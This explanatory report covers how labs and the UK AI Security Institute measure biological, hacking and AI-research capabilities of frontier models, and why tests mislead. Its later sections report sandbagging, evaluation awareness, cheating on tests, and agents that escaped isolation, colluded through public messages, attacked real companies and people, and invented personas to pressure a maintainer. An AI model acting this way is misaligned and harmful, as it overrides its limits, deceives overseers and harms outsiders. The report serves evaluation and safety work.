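Written plans leave out the hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested how well 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques could do that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study. Participants could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the study also provides some of the best public evidence about Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models.

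The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

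Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also got further on average, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

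So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it does not show that the models were useless. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, and the researchers had planned for even higher rates. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results are still evidence against very large effects from mid-2025 models when novices use them. The trial left out some obstacles that an attacker would face, such as finding the materials and setting up a laboratory. It also did not test newer models or people with more training.

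The UK AI Security Institute has run its own laboratory studies, and Transformer quotes its conclusion that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. The institute's trends report doesn't give the numbers behind this conclusion, so it is hard to compare with the Active Site trial.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

Many people find the laboratory results reassuring because they believe that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research institute RAND argue that this belief gives a false sense of security. They start from the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry he needed to build a bomb. From this case and earlier efforts to document work with viruses,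 they list what such a project needs to succeed, and argue that a model can put those elements into words. They then questioned three models from 2024, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from commercial synthetic DNA. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

One reply is that a person can have accurate instructions and still fail. Brent and McKelvey tested what the models said without having anyone follow the advice. One bomb-maker's success also doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The Active Site trial, published two months later, tested novices using better models, and almost all the novices failed to finish. They rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Hong and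 colleagues add that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

But it is not clear that poor manual skill caused the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a planning decision that needed only a computer. According to the original coding, 56 people with models made the right decision, and 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, which raises the success rate to as much as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. But the people who planned correctly may have been more able, so better advice would not necessarily have raised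 the others' success rate to 41%.

The disagreement is partly about what "tacit knowledge" covers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate basic techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, such as diagnosing a failure that no manual describes, which takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and note that thousands of students, some of them in high school, engineer organisms for an international competition each year. Most of these students have teachers, so the Active Site control group provides better evidence. More than half of that group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or a model, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge.

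Lack of practice is therefore an obstacle, but an unreliable one. It most hindered complete beginners who worked alone for eight weeks with models that made mistakes, and the models have since improved. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. No laboratory trial with such people appears to be public.

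### Why recent models count as CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic has not shown that its models can guide a novice through every step of making a weapon. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether a model has CB-1 ability. But Mythos Preview could give specific, usable information, save experts substantial time and combine knowledge from different fields, so Anthropic treats it as having the ability and applies filters that block dangerous answers. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent, as a precaution, as its first model to reach High in biology.

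CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19, and Anthropic interprets it as requiring help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short because its scientific judgement was poor. The model tended to propose complicated methods over simple ones that would work, and one expert said some of its suggestions would have guaranteed failure. It stated speculation as confidently as established fact, and it tended to develop a user's bad idea instead of objecting to it. It was also poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones, which matters more for a new weapon than a known one because there is no published method to follow.

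A second trial supported this judgement. Ten biologists with PhD-level training each had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological agent with Mythos Preview's help. Outside experts found no plan that was both likely to work and largely due to the model's help, and they saw no clear improvement over earlier models. The trial had no control group, so this result, too, depends on the graders' opinions. The specialists who had rated the model got further with it, and most of them produced a plan that they judged to have only narrow gaps. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model amplifies abilities people already have.

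Mythos Preview did much better at a narrower skill. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics gave it a small set of unpublished measurements and asked it to predict how well other RNA sequences would work and to design better ones. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. On average, the model beat three-quarters of them at both prediction and design, but it did not beat the best person at either. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological weapons.

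The margin has narrowed since then. In June 2026 Anthropic again placed its new model, Mythos 5, below CB-2. But its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 also had CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and that it was no more dangerous in this respect than Mythos 5.

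An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the next model in the series was also probably below CB-2, but criticized how little evidence supported the decision. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, and only three assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers also doubted that the RNA test had drawn out the model's full ability. They estimated that the people who took it had two to ten times the model's resources, since two or three hours of a specialist's time costs several hundred dollars and the model's allowance cost about $50.

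## How do labs measure hacking ability and the automation of AI research?

Hacking is easier to test than biological weapons because testers can let a model carry out a whole cyberattack on computers set up for the purpose and check whether the attack worked. The automation of AI research is harder to measure than either because the harm labs fear is faster progress, which testers can't measure with any single task.

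### From puzzles to networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models' hacking ability in 2023 by questioning them in a chat, and later gave them capture-the-flag puzzles, which security specialists also use in competitions. The player must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. These puzzles are easy to score, because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. AISI sorts its hacking tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert tasks. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

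Each puzzle tests one skill, so it doesn't test whether a model can string together dozens of steps across several machines, as a real attacker must. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that most puzzles are unrealistic and too simple, and that they rarely include the monitoring a defender would use. The puzzles had also stopped distinguishing between the best models. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the apprentice tasks, and that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well.

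Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If a model had a 95% chance of getting through each of 32 steps, and one failure ended the attack, it would succeed 0.95³² ≈ 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the effect is usually weaker, but a gap too small to notice on puzzles can still decide whether an attack succeeds.

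Taking over AISI's practice network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from a first look around to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish them. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score.

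Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. This is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery, because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but no model had solved Cooling Tower before. The Decoder described AISI's test environment as saturated.

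Some sceptics thought the alarm about Mythos Preview was excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. These results are a reason to doubt that Anthropic was far ahead, but they don't cast doubt on Mythos Preview's hacking ability. AISI's caution was better founded, because the test network was small and weakly defended and the result therefore didn't show whether the model could break into a secure one.

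### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the range that both Astra models later solved. It built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). When a range has no planted way in, failure is hard to interpret because the network might have no way in at all, but success is stronger evidence of ability than it would be on a range with a planted path.

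GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model usage, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

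A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve runs, so twelve successes don't prove that a model always succeeds. Even 78% would be far above the three in ten that Mythos Preview achieved in April on an easier network. The low cost also matters, because an attacker who obtained such a model without its safeguards could afford to try attacking many companies.

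Even apart from the disabled safeguards, the attack was easier than a real one because no one was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. These two conditions weaken the claim that the models could do the same to a real company, but they don't readily explain why two models always succeeded and an older one never did.

The lack of defenders may be the most important limitation of these tests. In a real company, software looks for suspicious activity, and a security team can disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password during an attack. On the ranges AISI used in April, a model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts, so it had no reason to avoid detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some idea of how much this leaves out, because it includes scores for evading detection, the skill that AISI's ranges test least.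 On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at attacking simulated networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. At evading detection it scored 52%, up from 51%.

Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with strong protections throughout. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. A model that could take over one of these ranges would be much more worrying.

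### Unknown flaws in real software

Labs can use simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. They also want to know whether it can break software that millions of people use. They often start with known flaws, because then they know a solution exists. MindFort describes ExploitBench as a set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to use each flaw to run code of its own choosing on a real version of Chrome.

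GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, while Goryachev reports 78.5% for the previous model. But Astra scored only 39.0% on a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its training text may have included descriptions of the older flaws, or the newer ones may have been harder to exploit. Either way, the perfect score did not mean that Astra could exploit every serious flaw in Chrome. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a similar test, so testers could still measure improvement.

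The last step is to have the model look for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Before its release, Astra found two and combined them in a single attack, and OpenAI told the software's maintainers. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra found exploitable flaws in browser and operating-system targets. A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem of this kind, and no test designer has made sure it can be solved. Testers have to isolate the model carefully to avoid another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

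A count of zero-days is still a poor score. Nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, so the count can't be turned into a percentage, and it rises with the time and money the lab spends searching. Once the maintainers fix a flaw, later models can't take quite the same test. But OpenAI needs this kind of evidence to apply its Critical threshold, which a model meets if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Two zero-days are not enough to show the first ability, and Zero Energy is closer to a test of the second. OpenAI rated both Astra models Critical, and AISI said that its results supported the rating.

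### Why AI research is harder to test

An AI researcher thinks of a way to improve a model, writes the code, runs an experiment, interprets the result and decides what to try next. If models did enough of this work, each generation could help build the next one sooner. To get warning of this, a lab has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without the models, which it can't observe directly.

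Scores on research tasks are an unreliable measure of how much a model speeds up a company's research. If researchers are mostly waiting for chips, even a model that passes every task may hardly change the pace. Researchers could also save a great deal of time with a model that fails half the tasks, once they learn which half to give it. Labs therefore use several indirect measures.

The simplest way to measure whether a model can automate AI research is a task suite, a collection of small research problems that are scored automatically. For instance, a model might have to make a training program run faster and be scored on how much time it saves. AISI has a suite of what it calls simplified AI research and development tasks, and Anthropic has used its own suite to judge how close its models are to working autonomously. These suites are most useful while models do badly on them, since a model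 that can't do the small parts of a researcher's job can't do the whole job. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were already saturated by February 2026.

**Task length.** METR measures how long a task a model can complete, so scores can keep rising after models master short tasks. METR times skilled people on tasks of different lengths, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. It may finish those tasks much faster than a person would, and it may still fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

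This scale has no top score, but it still needs tasks near the model's limit. Long tasks are expensive to write, and METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on them, so estimates for the strongest models can rest on a handful of problems. The tasks also need clear instructions and a clear way to score the result, and much research has neither. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this estimate applied to well-specified tasks.

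OpenAI has published figures on how well AI agents do the real work its researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that, of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

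These are real tasks, so the figures are more informative than most test scores. But the researchers chose what to delegate. The success rate will overstate what agents could do with all of a researcher's work if researchers delegate only the jobs that seem suitable, and it will understate the improvement in agents if researchers give better agents harder jobs. The spending figure shows how much researchers rely on AI, but not how much they gain from it.

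Failures also take time. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour explaining a three-hour task to an agent and checking the result, then does the task personally if the agent fails. With a 46% success rate, the task takes the researcher an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours, which is about 1.4 times as fast as working without the agent. If explaining and checking took an hour and 23 minutes, the agent would save no time.

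Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that this means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A system can meet this definition without being reliable on its own. In the October figures, agents can sometimes do several days' work but fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks when they have to finish alone. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published comparable figures on its own researchers' use of agents.

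**Staff surveys.** A lab can also ask the people who use its models every day. Anthropic has asked staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, and METR examined the survey as part of its February review. Employees notice things that an automatic score misses, such as whether a model asks a sensible question when a plan isn't working. But their answers depend on what each person means by "replace", and on whether they picture the model as it is or after months of extra work on the tools around it. People who estimate how much faster AI makes them have to compare their speed with how fast they would work without it, which gets harder as they forget what that was like. The respondents also work for a company whose plans could depend on their answers.

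**Replacement tests.** Anthropic tries to answer the same question more objectively with CoBench, a test based on real research and development work at the company. Its Risk Report of August 2026 covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. The best-known scores come from two commentaries on the report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), gives the same figure for Model 2 and adds that Anthropic's human researchers succeed 85% of the time.

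**Trends in overall capability.** A capability index combines the results of many tests into one number. If a lab plots the index for each new model against time, a steeper line is a sign that progress is speeding up, whatever the cause. The scores on Anthropic's index, which Xinzhiyuan also reports, rank the three models differently from CoBench:

| | CoBench | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
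| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 158.91 |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 161.29 |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | 162.79 |
| Anthropic's researchers | 85% | – |

Mythos 5 scores higher than Mythos Preview on the index but lower on CoBench, the test of Anthropic's own work. The CoBench difference may be due to chance. If CoBench had 100 separate tasks, each score would have a standard error of about five points, more than the gap between the two models. Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 12.5 points on CoBench but only 1.5 on the index. Mowshowitz equates those 1.5 points with about a month of progress, and guesses that they understate how good Model 2 is because Anthropic didn't give it many general skills. A lab could therefore build a model that was unusually good at AI research but scored only slightly higher on the index.

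The index has two other drawbacks as a warning sign. A lab needs results from several models to tell a steeper trend from one good result, and by then the acceleration will have been going on for months. A steeper trend could also come from more chips or more staff, so the lab needs other evidence to work out how much is due to AI.

### What Anthropic lost when its tests saturated

Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident in its assessment of this risk than in earlier Risk Reports, because its most concrete, task-based tests had saturated and it was seeing early signs of acceleration. As long as models failed those tests, Anthropic could argue that they were nowhere near replacing its researchers, and an outsider could check the argument against the scores. Once models passed, the scores could not show whether a model was slightly better than the tests required or could do most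 of a research team's work.

AISI had the same problem with its networks and replaced The Last Ones within months. A harder research test is more difficult to make than a harder network, because it would have to resemble the work that models still do badly, such as choosing which problem is worth a month of effort. Experts may disagree for a year about whether that choice was right. People would also have to take the test to provide a human score. Model 2 scores about 22 points below the human researchers on CoBench, so that test can still measure improvement, but its tasks come from work that somebody at Anthropic has already thought of and defined.

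Anthropic therefore had to rely more on judgement. It concluded that its models had not replaced its research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also found that Claude writes most of the code in the company's products and systems, and that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A doubling of progress is part of how the RSP defines the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The same evidence could support both Anthropic's and METR's readings, which was less likely when models were still failing the tests.

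### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

Claude could write most of a company's code without doubling the speed of its research, because writing code is only one part of a project. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for running experiments on the company's chips. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the coding takes one week and the project takes seven. The researcher can truthfully report a fourfold gain in coding, even though the project is only about 1.4 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks.

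The researcher could use the three spare weeks to prepare another experiment, but that experiment would need chips too. If the chips are already busy, the queue gets longer and the company gets few extra results. Some of the extra work is also less valuable than the work researchers were already doing. Researchers who can get a chart or a small tool in minutes will ask for many that they would never have spent a day making, so their output can grow much faster than their discoveries.

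Labs improve their models by buying more chips and training on more data, as well as through better research. If half of a lab's progress came from research and half from additional hardware, doubling the pace of research would speed up overall progress by only 50%.

AI could also speed up research in ways that don't show up in the amount of code a researcher writes. A model could help researchers choose better experiments, which would get more out of the same chips, or make training more efficient, which would have the same effect as adding chips. A lab that measured only coding could therefore overestimate the acceleration while AI mainly helped researchers program faster, and underestimate it once AI began to improve their choice of experiments.

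## What can make a test misleading or unsafe?

A test understates a model's abilities if the testers fail to get its best work, or if the model recognises the test and holds back. It overstates them if the model cheats. Tests can also do harm. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models taking hacking tests had attacked real companies or people.

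### Weak elicitation

A success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure shows only that the model couldn't do the task with the instructions, tools and time it had. If a lab argues that a model is safe because it can't do something, the lab therefore has to show that its testers tried hard to get the model to do it.

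The easiest way to improve a model's performance on a test is to give it better instructions. A model often does better on a hard problem if the tester asks it to reason step by step before answering. Tools also help. A model that can run code can check whether part of an attack works and correct it instead of guessing. Extra training on similar tasks can bring out abilities that instructions alone don't. Testers also use helpful-only models so that they don't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

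A test can also mislead if it stops a model too early. Mythos Preview was still making progress on AISI's 32-step network as it neared its token limit. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising such limits changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A lab that used the same limit for every model could therefore misjudge both their capabilities and the rate of progress.

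Another simple way to raise a score is to let the model try again. If a model has a probability p of succeeding in one attempt, it has a probability 1 − p of failing. If the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A test can miss a dangerous ability if it gives the model too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a tester who gives it one attempt has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, and might conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Even 20 failures in a row don't rule out a useful ability, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time.

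The formula overstates the gain when attempts fail for the same reason. If a model always solves five of a hundred tasks and never solves the rest, its score stays at 5% even after twenty attempts at each task. The formula also understates the gain when one attempt helps another. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent left public messages with instructions that later agents found and used.

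Extra attempts also help more in some fields than in others. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack has worked, but a novice with twenty different protocols for making a virus would have to try them in a laboratory to find out which, if any, was right.

Labs have sometimes left out even methods that take few resources. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had done this in some of its tests. According to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had noted these gaps in an internal report and then began to track them systematically.

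Testers now do much more to draw out everything a model can do. For the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reduced its models' refusals and switched off its filters (OpenAI, 2026), and some agents used enormous amounts of reasoning. Anthropic and AISI also run hacking tests without the filters that protect released models. Even so, the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 doubted that an allowance of about $50 was enough to show the model's full ability on its RNA test.

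Cheating can make a test overstate a model's skill. A model that looks up the answer to a puzzle hasn't shown the skill the puzzle was meant to measure, though it may have shown another. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Testers can't detect cheating from the score, so they have to read the record of what the model did. AISI has released a program called Transect to help them.

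### Why labs need a safety margin

Labs test at intervals, and models improve between tests. If a lab waited for a test to show a dangerous ability, its models might already have had that ability for months. The lab therefore has to act at a score below the one that would show the ability. How far below depends on how fast its models are improving and how long it needs to prepare safeguards.

Suppose a lab decides that a model becomes dangerous when it completes 50% of a set of tasks, and that its models gain at most 10 points between tests. The lab should then act once a model scores 40%. A model that scores 39% can wait for the next test, when it should score no more than 49%. But if progress becomes twice as fast, the model could reach 59% before the next test. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, which is a reason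 to distrust any margin based on older trends.

Anthropic's first RSP called for a margin large enough that a model with about six times the training scale of the tested one would still be below the danger level. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic said that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this. The company would have had to predict the score of a model it hadn't yet trained, and its methods couldn't do that confidently. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

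Scores can jump suddenly from one model to the next, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network. Part of such a jump can come from counting only completed attacks, because small gains in reliability add up over a long attack. Recording how far each model got might give a lab more warning.

The margin also has to cover mistakes in the test itself. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety lab, points to a provision in the European Union's Code of Practice that developers should allow for the limitations and uncertainties of their risk assessments. If users later find a better way to prompt a model, its measured ability can rise without further training. A margin that allowed only for the next model would not cover this increase.

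### Models that recognise a test

A wider margin helps less if a model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research writes that recent frontier models have shown evaluation awareness and have even expressed it in words. Models can also learn about their testers. In April 2026, AISI described an agent it had placed in an isolated environment, with some measures to hide where it was running. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

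A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. In capability tests, the worry is that a model will deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Opus 4.6 may have done this in a biology trial, but that is unproven. In propensity tests, a model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than it would elsewhere.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if some dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a dangerous tendency, and that a test detects 18 of them and never flags a safe model. Of the 82 models that pass, two are dangerous, or about 2%. Now suppose that half of the 18 recognise the test and behave well. The test then detects only nine, and 11 of the 91 models that pass are dangerous, or about 12%. A pass still lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from the original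 20%, but by much less than the lab thinks.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, it mainly disagreed about how sensitive the tests of the model's behaviour were. Anthropic had argued, among other things, that the model was unable to undermine those tests. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened them, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It recommended a deeper investigation, including a search for misaligned reasoning that the model might be disguising.

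Testers respond by making tests more realistic and by comparing the results with models' behavior in real work. They also read the reasoning that a model writes as it works, rerun tests with details changed, and examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has identified the situation as a test. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. None of these methods is conclusive, because a model doesn't always write down what influences it, and a fully realistic test of a dangerous situation would itself be dangerous.

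### Tests that reached real systems

To draw out a model's full hacking ability, testers remove its filters, give it a hard target and leave it to work for hours. In 2026 that combination led to attacks on outsiders.

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had done it during an internal test. OpenAI describes the incident in detail in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym. Agents that were stuck, mostly on those 198, looked for solutions elsewhere.

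OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They found flaws in the systems that isolated them, got online and left messages for one another, so one agent's discoveries helped the others. Agents running a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Some agents read the messages and refused to join in. One hesitated because the attack looked unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent gave it permission.

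The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also used accounts on four other services. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Much of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but had read online that the grader would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version didn't, so it would have counted a stolen answer as a success.

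Hugging Face detected the break-in and stopped it. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in July didn't realise how serious the problem was. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

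The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, all involving Irregular's test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have access, so they didn't need to break out of the test environments to get it.

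In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. It identified the company as real in all four runs but continued. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third exercise, an internal research model broke into a company's application, identified the target as real, and stopped. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic reached before publishing had noticed anything.

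Anthropic's search had also missed some records. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Before disclosing it, Anthropic had widened its search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and had found no other case as serious. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a similar review.

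The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a real attacker would. It ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. On 4 August, AISI disclosed that agents in 10 of those runs had taken 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

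UK AISI found no harm from the attacks, but acknowledged that several had failed only narrowly, because people were careful. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. That mistake can't fully explain the attacks, since agents sometimes attacked outsiders even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

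AISI and the labs were not the only ones affected. CyberScoop reported that a private testing company had also found models exploiting real systems.

### Did the models know that their targets were real?

In July Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on how it had set up the tests. The models had written that they were in a simulation, which seemed a reasonable mistake because that was in their instructions. Anthropic changed its mind in September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that Mythos 5 was on the real internet hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. The company regretted relying on the model's own account of what it believed.

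The research model that stopped its attack by itself also looks less reassuring now. Anthropic cited it in July as a reason for cautious optimism, but when the company reran the incident, the model continued the attack most of the time.

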